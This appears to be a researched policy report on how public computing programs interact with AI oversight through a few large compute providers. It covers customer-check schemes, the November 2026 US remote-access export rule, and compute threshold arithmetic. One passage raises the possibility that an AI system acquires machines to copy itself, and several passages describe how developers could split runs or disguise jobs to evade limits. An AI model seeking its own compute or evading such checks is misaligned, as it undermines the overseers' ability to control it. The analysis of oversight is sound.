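# Public Computing Programs and Oversight of AI Through a Few Large Computing Providers

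## Background: why oversight relies on concentrated compute, and why governments want to spread it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A few companies own most of the machines that provide it, which makes it easier for governments to use compute to oversee the most capable AI systems, as they want to do. Because ownership is so concentrated, governments also pay to give universities, start-ups and public bodies access to computing power.

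The machines are AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, is the usual standard of comparison. To make a model, a developer carries out a training run, in which thousands of chips process text or images for weeks or months and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The chips process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The size of a run is its number of operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Laws that attach duties to large runs set their thresholds at figures such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes compute every time someone uses it.

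*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, loosely defines public compute as schemes that use government money to give particular groups access to computing resources. It sorts the schemes into four types: general-purpose supercomputers, machines built specifically for AI, networks of smaller facilities, and vouchers or subsidies for commercial cloud services.

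### Why compute is easier to watch than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why a government might oversee AI through its hardware. Developers have found that using more compute reliably produces more capable models, and the compute used for notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because they are information, and anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues derive four useful properties from that.

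Compute is detectable because a cluster for a large training run holds thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts and fills a building that needs permits and a power connection. Overseers can find most such buildings in satellite images, though an owner could hide one underground. The images don't show anything about the models inside, so an overseer needs the owner's records for that. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm.

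Compute can be measured in two ways, which Sastry and colleagues distinguish. One can count a cluster's chips and look up their speed, or count the operations used to train a particular model. The hardware count shows whether a cluster could have trained a model of a given size, while legal thresholds refer to the operation count.

Finally, few firms supply compute. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of those chips. Nvidia at the time held over 90% of the market for data center GPUs, the most common type of AI chip.

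Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties: visibility (knowing who develops what), enforcement of rules, and allocation (influencing who gets to build AI). Under allocation, they include redistributing AI development across and within countries. They therefore present both monitoring compute and spreading it as ways to govern AI.

In a summary of *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* for the research institute GovAI, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues also warn that compute governance can infringe civil liberties, prop up those already in power and entrench authoritarian regimes. Giving more people access to records creates more chances for private or commercial information to leak. Central control over a scarce resource invites abuse by officials and capture by companies. They add that several of the report's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and call suspicion on that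 score healthy. Compute governance can also fail, because better algorithms lower the compute that a given capability needs and some specialized models need little to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. Among other safeguards, they propose leaving small-scale computing out of the rules altogether, which matters a good deal for public programs.

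### Three kinds of concentration

Arguments about "concentrated compute" often conflate three facts that could change independently: few companies make the chips, few companies or sites hold them, and few developers use them for very large runs.

Five companies design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Chip Sales* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the total, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the remainder. The other two companies are AMD and Huawei. The older figure of 90% for Nvidia is not comparable because it covers only GPUs, and Google and Amazon design other types of chip.

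Ownership has recently become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though it cautions that its data miss some owners. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers a longer period, using public information on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. In its dataset, companies' share of total performance rose from 40% to 80%, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%. About three-quarters of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset captures only 10–20% of the world total because many owners publish nothing, but Pilz and colleagues think the overall split is still broadly right. The growth rates also suggest a shift toward companies, with the leading company systems growing 2.7-fold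 a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold.

Owning AI chips is different from using them, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* stresses, because some of the largest developers own almost none. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by five large developers at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.

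| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (90% interval) | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Mostly rented, from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Its parent's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Mostly rented, from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Its parent's, plus some rented |
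| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's operating stock at that date at around 16 million, which would make the five developers' share 38%. If new chips take two quarters to install instead of one, the estimated stock falls to 12 million and the share rises to about half. Either way, much AI compute is used outside the best-known laboratories, including in advertising and recommendation systems and by smaller model developers. That may change. Epoch AI gives an illustration, not a forecast, in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world total, keep growing a third faster than it, and use roughly 80% within five years.

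Customer checks, which require cloud companies to establish who is renting their machines, depend on there being few providers. Sastry and colleagues argue for these checks on the grounds that, outside China, a few cloud companies hold most of the data centers able to train large models, and most development happens on rented chips. An authority can then ask a handful of firms about thousands of customers. As the table shows, this doesn't work for every developer. The checks can reveal OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google DeepMind is part of Google rather than a customer in the usual sense, and a company that trains on its own chips has no provider to ask. A developer can also become a provider within a few months, as xAI (now part of SpaceX) did in 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI had built for itself.

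A compute threshold places the reporting duty on the developer, who knows the size of its own training run wherever the run took place. In principle, it would work with a thousand computing providers. It does require that few enough developers exceed the threshold for an authority to read their reports. It also assumes that the dangerous models are the large ones, which better algorithms make less true each year. Having few providers helps only when someone wants to check a developer's figure against independent records.

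The small number of chip makers matters earlier in the supply chain, for export controls or a chip registry. A registry can show that a university bought 4,000 H100s, but not what the university did with them.

Public programs affect these three kinds of concentration differently. A state that builds a supercomputer buys from the same few chip makers, so chip making stays as concentrated as before. But the state adds a computing provider, possibly one that no customer-check rule covers. Vouchers for commercial clouds add no provider, and Davies and Vipra worry that they may simply subsidize the incumbents. A program adds a large developer only if it gives a single user enough computing time for a large run.

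### The gap between companies and universities

Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and Epoch AI found none from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) also attributes most highly compute-intensive projects to industry, and cites the cost of buying or renting chips as a key reason.

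Academics have modest computing resources. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing, partly because of price. A university could buy a server with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, for under $200,000, while reserving the same machine from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The sample was small and recruited through social media and academic chat groups, but *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found similar limits. Of the 229 language researchers who answered, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs, and fifteen people had access to 86% of all the chips reported. Much academic computing therefore already happens on campus machines, which checks on cloud customers don't cover.

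Published papers give little information about how much computing power researchers use. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and found a median of four GPUs among the accepted ones, but only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs. They also asked authors about their GPU use. In the 140 cases where they could compare an author's answer with the paper, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for unpublished experiments.

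It is less clear whether compute is what researchers most lack. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 US researchers. For their most significant project, 90% rated specialized knowledge or talent as very or extremely important to its success, and 52% rated large amounts of compute that highly. If their budget had doubled, about half would have hired people first and a fifth would have bought compute. Academics reported using no fewer GPU-hours than industry researchers for their most demanding projects, although more academics than industry researchers said their needs had outgrown their access. Researchers who already used a lot of compute were the most worried about it.

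In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) compare papers' computing resources with their citations. Among papers from three leading language-research conferences that gave enough detail, the top fifth by GPU capability accounted for 84–90% of the capability in 2020–2023 but only 27–32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. Hao and colleagues do find a link between compute and citations, which is stronger when they measure raw computing speed than when they count GPUs.

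These results should temper the larger claims for public compute, though they largely miss research that nobody attempted for lack of hardware. Gelles and colleagues ran their survey months before ChatGPT appeared, and a researcher with four GPUs seldom plans a project that needs four thousand, so seldom has one to abandon. Chen and colleagues could study only papers that had been written. Khandelwal and colleagues found that most of their respondents would run experiments needing more compute if they had the hardware, and that only 17% did any pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of making a model), all of it on models under a billion parameters. The evidence supports public compute as a way to let outsiders do one expensive kind of research, but it looks doubtful as a general remedy for inequality in the field. Use of shared machines is also concentrated. Allen and Taufer report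 that the top tier of US research universities took about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems between 2014 and 2023.

The form of the help may matter as much as the amount. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 scientific papers and found that grants of hardware or supercomputer time were associated with more work that modifies AI models and more use of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Cloud credits from industry were associated with closed models. These are correlations, and researchers who already want open models may seek out public machines. The paper also describes the premise that public access broadens participation as contested and largely untested.

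Governments have motives besides research. Davies and Vipra describe national competitiveness and independence from foreign companies as reasons for public investment, and note a tension between these goals and the wish for a wider range of public-interest uses. A government will allocate its machines in a few large blocks if it wants a national champion, and in many small ones if it wants broad access.

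### Two formulas

Block size decides whether a public program ever meets a compute threshold, and two rules of thumb make the comparison possible. The first estimates what a model cost to train:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25, operations. With 500 billion parameters and 34 trillion tokens, it takes about 10^26.

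The rule assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters are counted. The rule also leaves out the extra arithmetic needed for very long inputs. It covers a single training run, and excludes failed attempts, experiments and the compute used to generate text for later stages of training. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

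The other formula gives what a machine can deliver:

compute delivered = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The H100's peak speed is roughly 10^15 operations a second. This is consistent with figures from Pilz and colleagues for xAI's supercomputer Colossus, which in March 2025 had 200,000 chips of this class and a total peak speed of 2.0 × 10^20 operations a second. At 40% utilization, one such chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A run of 10^25 operations in 90 days needs about 3,200 chips, and one of 10^26 needs about 32,000.

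The number of chips needed depends on the assumed utilization of 40%. At 20%, the smaller run needs 6,400 chips, and at 60% it needs about 2,100. With default settings, training runs by Khandelwal and colleagues took six times as long as the chips' specifications implied, and careful tuning then made them 4.3 times faster on average. These results correspond to utilizations of roughly 17% and 70%. However, those runs used at most eight GPUs, and chips spend more time waiting for one another when a run uses thousands. The number of chips also depends on the number format. The 10^15 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 runs about twice as fast in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, so a run that used 8-bit throughout would need about half as many chips. Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on 8-bit speeds, so they can be converted only loosely into the figures here.

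Four A100s running for 18 days, a generous academic allowance, deliver at most 2 × 10^21 operations at peak speed, or one five-thousandth of 10^25. Khandelwal and colleagues mention a much larger Swiss initiative, with 10,000 H100s for all the country's universities. A single team using the whole machine at 40% utilization would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in just under ten months. Colossus, as it stood in March 2025, would reach 10^25 in about 35 hours and 10^26 in about two weeks.

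### Where the two policies collide

Spreading compute makes AI harder to oversee when the compute moves to machines whose operators have no duty to check or report, and a single user can also get enough of it, from one program or several combined, to train a model that an overseer would want to know about. Adding users does not by itself create this problem. An overseer can still get information about ten thousand customers from one provider, and ten thousand teams with four GPUs each stay far below any threshold in use. A public program can avoid the problem by giving each user only a small amount of machine time, but then it can never support a large training run. A program that does support large runs can avoid it only by keeping and passing on the records that a cloud company would keep under a customer-check rule.

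However, if oversight works through a handful of companies, regulators have a reason to keep the number small. This is one way those companies could become entrenched, as Heim and colleagues warn.

Safety visibility is an overseer's ability to know what happens on a machine in time to act on it. Public statistics provide little of it. Epoch AI's estimates give users and amounts of compute for five companies, but only in aggregate and months later. A fuller account requires answers to five questions, which apply equally to cloud companies, university centers and state supercomputers.

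1. Who is using the machine? An account may stand for a student, a whole department or a firm behind a reseller, and the answer has to reach whoever directs the work.
2. How much are they using? The unit is operations, or chips and days that convert into operations, with a user's separate projects added together.
3. For what? The same chips can train a new model, adapt an existing one, serve a chatbot or simulate the weather.
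4. What came out? If the work produced a model, an overseer needs to know what it can do, what tests its makers ran and whether others can download it.
5. Who is told, and when? A complete log in a computing center's archive is of no use to a safety authority that never receives it, or that receives it a year after the model's release.

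## Customer checks for cloud computing in the United States

A cloud company knows from its billing records how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Unless the law requires it, the company need not find out who is behind an account, and it has little reason to tell a government. U.S. officials have approached this problem mostly through export controls, which for years did not cover cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau still held this view when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100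 could rent one. Its view had not changed when it revised the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

### A scheme borrowed from banking

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government treat large compute providers somewhat as it treats banks. Banks must identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns corporate customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. The Commerce Department would run a similar scheme for compute, limited to the very largest customers.

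The proposed limit is a number of operations, starting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. For GPT-4, that was somewhat above 10^25. Only a handful of models would have reached the limit in 2023. Government and industry would revise it regularly, and could lower it if algorithms improve or raise it if defenses against misuse improve.

A provider can apply such a limit without looking at anyone's code, because it bills by the chip-hour and chip-hours can be converted into operations. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. But the bill doesn't show utilization, so to be sure of missing nobody, a provider would have to assume peak speed and start its checks at about 2.8 million chip-hours. Customers also buy in installments, so Egan and Heim want providers to monitor usage continuously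 and begin the checks before a customer reaches the limit.

For each such customer the provider would record:

- the company's name, legal form, registered office, tax number and proof of incorporation, with lists of its directors and senior managers
- the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of key staff and of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least a quarter of it
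- the general purpose of the computing, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it
- its own decisions to provide or refuse compute above the limit.

The provider would check the company's statements against government registries, then watch for use that doesn't fit the declared purpose, such as activity typical of training from a customer that had said it was running a finished model. Egan and Heim note that an AI system might one day try to acquire machines for itself, for instance to make copies of itself. Requiring every customer to be a real legal entity would also make this harder.

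The provider would keep most of this information in its own files and report only customers that match a high-risk profile drawn up by the government: companies on sanctions lists, companies with strong ties to a country of concern, and companies whose money has no clear source. The suggested profile also includes anyone who requests far more compute than current leading models need. The government would therefore hear about a sudden jump in scale, but an established developer with known owners could train an ordinary frontier model without triggering a report. An official would have to ask for the records, which Egan and Heim intend to be available for investigations. Anyone adapting this scheme for safety oversight would probably want to require routine reports on customers above the compute limit. That would take only a small change to the rules but would affect customers considerably.

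Egan and Heim describe how such schemes have failed in banking. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Customers then learned to split deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring, and Congress made it a crime. A developer could similarly avoid a compute limit by dividing a project into smaller pieces or spreading it over several providers. A provider can check whether several of its accounts belong to one customer, but detecting a customer who uses several providers requires those companies to share information. Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may limit such sharing, so they ask the government to publish guidance on what competitors may tell each other.

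They advised against a blanket ban on Chinese access to cloud computing, partly because renting out computing power gives the United States more control than selling chips. Nobody can recall an exported chip or control how it is used, and the buyer can combine it with others. A cloud provider can measure a customer's use and cut it off at any time. They proposed refusing compute above the limit only to organizations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled American goods.

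### What a provider can observe

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) go beyond customer checks and give compute providers a broader job with four roles. They compare providers with airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding on the government's behalf.

| Role | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, data and machines from theft and attack | Stopping thieves from copying a model's parameters |
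| Record keeper | Keeps high-level data on who uses how much | Letting investigators trace a model to a customer after an incident |
| Verifier | Actively checks identities and some properties of the work | Confirming that a developer reported a run above a legal threshold |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access | Refusing machines to a developer without a required license |

In their scheme, reporting to an authority is separate. They also point out that usage records would show policymakers how compute is distributed across a country, which the designers of a public program need to know too.

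A provider's ability to perform the middle two roles depends on what it can see. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can probably use bills and basic technical data about its hardware to work out how much compute a job has used and what general type of job it is, such as large-scale training or inference. Egan and Heim suggest similar clues, since training and inference tend to use different kinds of cluster, with different connections between chips and different patterns of chip-hours, and the customer usually specifies these when ordering. Operators of shared research computers keep comparable job records.

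A provider cannot tell in this way what data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, because checking either requires access to the customer's code and data. Some cloud companies have deliberately made such access impossible by offering "confidential computing" services, which shield a customer's data even from the owner of the machine. Heim and colleagues hope that later versions of this technology will let a customer prove a specific fact, such as having run a test, without revealing anything else, but they say this still needs research. Even the coarser classification might fail if a customer disguises one kind of job as another, which they list as an unsolved problem.

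A well-run customer check can establish who is using a machine, how much they are using it, and roughly what for, but not what the computing produced. An overseer who wants to know whether a model is dangerous still has to ask the developer. The scheme's main value seems to be that the overseer would know which developer to ask, which is a more modest role than that of an "enforcer".

The work also counts a company's internal use as compute provision, so that a developer couldn't avoid the duties by owning its machines. Egan and Heim had left this question for further study. Counting internal use would cover Google and Meta, which ordinary customer checks miss, but would require a company to verify itself.

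### A rule for foreign customers, never completed

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to run a Customer Identification Program. They would have collected details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses from foreign customers, and made sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's purchase could lead to the training of a large AI model usable in cyberattacks. The proposal left the technical definition of such a model for later. It drew on a January 2021 presidential order about foreign hackers who rent American servers and on Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which dealt with AI.

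Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal would have required identity checks for foreign customers of every size, even someone renting a single server, and exempted American customers from both the full checks and the reports, however much compute they used. Providers would still have had to establish which of their customers were foreign. Heim and colleagues argued for adding domestic customers at frontier scale, on the grounds that AI safety risks can arise at home too. A California bill would have required operators of large clusters to check these customers, but the law that the state eventually passed dropped that duty.

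The department had not finalized its proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the order behind the AI reports, on January 20, 2025. The 2021 order on identity checks remained in force, but the next binding rule on remote access came through the export regulations.

### A university's cloud account, and a bill in Congress

Meanwhile Reuters had shown that remote access was ordinary. In August 2024 it reported, based on public procurement records, that Chinese universities and research institutes were buying American cloud services that ran on chips they could not legally import. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through a Chinese intermediary on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s for an unspecified project. These purchases did not break American export rules because the chips themselves were not exported to China.

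The Shenzhen University case is often cited as evidence of a loophole, and it is, but the amount was tiny. Even at $2 per H100-hour, a low price for the time, $28,000 buys 14,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10^22 operations, one five-hundredth of 10^25. Egan and Heim's scheme would not have covered the account. The 2024 proposal would have produced an identity record if the intermediary had done its job, but no report about AI. Detecting the university would have required a check on every account, rather than only on those above a high limit.

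Some members of Congress wanted to settle the legal question with legislation. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the export-control statute so that the Commerce Department could regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled chips the same way it regulates exports of the chips. The House passed the bill in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The House passed a new version by a wide margin in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

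### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's own rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding immediately, though the public can still comment. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind.) The rule targets rented data centers in third countries. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, gives the example of Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore that is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

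Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. In export law "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The bureau now uses the customer check of 2023 for a different purpose. It expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership.

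The duty also continues after a chip is sold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the rule, the duty applies when a data center changes how it uses chips it already has, even if the current owner took no part in the original export. For example, a Norwegian company that bought H100s in 2025 for Norwegian customers would need a license before giving a Chinese tenant a significant amount of compute in 2027. Foreign servers with only a small proportion of American parts are also covered, because the usual exemption for minor American content doesn't apply.

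Data centers that supplied such customers before the rule appeared have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". Comments are due by January 19, 2027. The bureau will judge applications case by case, so a license requirement is not a ban. It already reviews some chip sales to buyers in China this way, including sales of Nvidia's H200.

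Two other parts of the rule matter for public programs. The first adds a license requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The second formally repeals most of the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled exports of the parameters of some advanced closed models. The new rule instead targets particular customers, wherever they rent computing. The bureau had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

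The license requirement applies to exports and to transfers inside foreign countries, so a Chinese company that rents chips in a Virginia data center appears to fall outside it. The bureau's text refers to data centers "wherever located" in one place and to "overseas" ones in another, but a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported. Wiley Rein reads the rule as narrowing, but not entirely overturning, the bureau's old position on cloud computing. The Remote Access Security Act would go further because it concerns remote access itself.

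### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

Compute becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that American export law uses for the power of AI chips. For one chip,

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × number of bits in each operand

where one multiplication plus one addition counts as two operations, and the highest result across the chip's number formats is the one that counts. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic it is twice as fast with operands half as long, so the result is the same. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. The limit also corresponds to about 2,400 of the older A100s, or to 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

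To see what such a cluster can do, divide 12,000,000 by 16. The result is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, 16-bit operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so at 40% utilization:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24

That is roughly 10^25 operations a year.

Egan and Heim started from nearly the same number, but they counted operations, whereas the rule counts machines. A customer with 3,200 H100s, enough for a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days, is at four times the limit from the first day. A customer with 750 can stay just below the limit indefinitely and reach the same total in a little over a year, which is enough for serious work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3, its December 2024 model, on H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That run would take about five months on 750 H800s.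 A run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on 750 H100s, so the limit does keep the largest runs out of any one unlicensed data center.

The rule counts the compute in any one data center, or in several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. This stops an operator from avoiding the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. It doesn't clearly stop a customer from renting 700 chips from each of five unrelated companies. Training a single model across all five would be slow and awkward, but a developer can easily divide experiments and inference among them, and these take up much of its compute. Egan and Heim described the same structuring problem, which no single provider can detect.

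It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. The bureau refers in one place to compute supplied to "companies" and in another to "an entity", and the two law firms' summaries differ in the same way. Under a per-customer limit, a data center could serve ten Chinese firms with 500 H100s each, while under a combined limit even two such firms would exceed it.

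### Headquarters, and what the customer does

Whether the data center control applies depends on where the customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. An operator in Norway needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese weather-forecasting company. The control doesn't apply if a company based in Paris rents 50,000 of the same chips in the same building to train a model that finds and exploits flaws in software. The bureau's reasons for the rule concern dangerous work, including weapons design, cyberattacks and espionage, but the license requirement doesn't depend on what the customer does with the chips.

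The one exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, which need no license because the bureau considers them less of a threat. An operator who relies on this exception has to know what its customer is running, which a provider can observe only roughly. Case-by-case review also lets officials ask what an applicant's customer intends, but only for customers from the listed countries, and only if someone applies.

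This makes sense for the rule's purpose, which is to keep American technology from strategic rivals, but it leaves a safety authority without information about most of the field. The five large developers that together used at least a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 are all American, and the rule does not require their cloud providers to report on them.

### Public machines and university users abroad

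The rule can apply to a publicly funded computer. Its duties fall on the owner or operator of an overseas data center, or on any other party that makes the transfer, and the bureau's statement of its scope makes no exception for public owners. Whether the rule applies depends on whether the machine contains covered chips and how much of it serves restricted customers. The planned Swiss system with 10,000 H100s has about thirteen times the limit, so its operator would need a license to give a Chinese-owned company 8% of it. A university cluster with a few hundred H100s could not exceed the limit on its own.

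The rule is harder to apply to universities. The bureau refers to both companies and entities, and a Chinese university is plainly "an entity headquartered in" China but not a company in the ordinary sense. Several are already on the Entity List, and the cautious reading for an operator is that universities count. A Chinese doctoral student at a Swiss university should not count, since the test is where the organization is headquartered and the text doesn't mention the nationality of individuals. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" and compute supplied "to or for" an organization, so in a joint project it could apply to large jobs that Swiss researchers ran on behalf of a partner in Beijing.

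The units are poorly suited to public machines because research computing centers usually grant machine time. A project might use 1,000 chips for two days and then none for a month. Two days on 1,000 H100s is about 7 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of what a customer just under the limit can perform in a year. On a literal reading, though, the project had access to nearly 16,000,000 TPP. Centers that lend large parts of a machine for short periods have good reason to comment before January 19.

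For start-ups on public machines, the ownership test requires more information than most application forms collect. If a company is registered in Zurich, for example, a center would have to know who its ultimate parent is and notice if the parent changed during the project. Scientists who judge research proposals are not used to doing this. The test would also give a public program a reason to collect the ownership records that a safety authority would want.

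### Privacy, cost and the position of the largest clouds

Cloud companies sell privacy along with computing, and customers with valuable models don't want the provider inspecting their work. Egan and Heim cite the 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple as a sign of how strongly companies and the public may resist intrusions on privacy. They argue that the scheme needs only chip-hours, cluster types and network layouts, which the provider already has. Because the checks use only this information, they can't reveal what a model does. This addresses concerns about code and data better than concerns about personal information. A file of owners' home addresses and identity numbers is sensitive however little it reveals about their software, and so is sharing customers' details among competing providers. That seems tolerable when the checks apply to a handful of enormous customers, but the 2024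 proposal would have created such files on foreign customers of every size.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They argue that a high limit would confine customer checks in cloud computing to a few providers that can afford them, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia. This depends on how high the limit is. They had in mind training runs like GPT-4's, with an estimated cost of $50 million. The limit in force since November works out at about 760 H100s, which would cost $13 million a year to rent at $2 an hour each, and plenty of smaller cloud companies own that many. If the limit applies to each customer separately, such a company need not look very closely at a customer with eight chips. If it applies to all customers from the listed countries together, every small account counts toward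 it, and the cost falls hardest on the providers with the fewest lawyers, which would include university centers.

Any fixed cost of this kind favors companies that are already large. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this concern and note that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining the ties between cloud companies and AI developers. They expect their proposals to have a limited effect, because these cover only providers with very large clusters and customers whose jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but they say the question needs a broader analysis. Microsoft's early support for customer checks suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the largest providers don't expect to be harmed by them. The checks could also give providers more information about their competitors. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it.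 Google already knows how many chip-hours Anthropic uses, but under a fuller scheme it might also hold Anthropic's statements of purpose and evidence about its safety practices, which is an argument for sending those directly to a public authority.

The November rule gives companies headquartered in the United States another advantage, separate from the cost of checks. In the five countries with the new license requirement, these companies can receive advanced chips without a license if the exporter files its reports. A Brazilian or Malaysian state that wants to build a public supercomputer with the same chips needs a license, regardless of who will use it. The state could avoid the wait by buying computing hours from an American cloud company, but its public compute program would then add to the business of the few large providers.

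## The 10^26 threshold and the frontier models that fall below it

A compute threshold puts the duty on whoever trains the model, so it doesn't depend on where a customer has its headquarters. Most such rules require some safety work as well as a report. The usual American threshold, 10^26, comes from Executive Order 14110 of 2023, and California, New York and Illinois have since written it into law, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The European Union uses 10^25.

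In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A model that falls below this threshold may also be small enough for a publicly funded machine to train.

### Why regulators chose training compute

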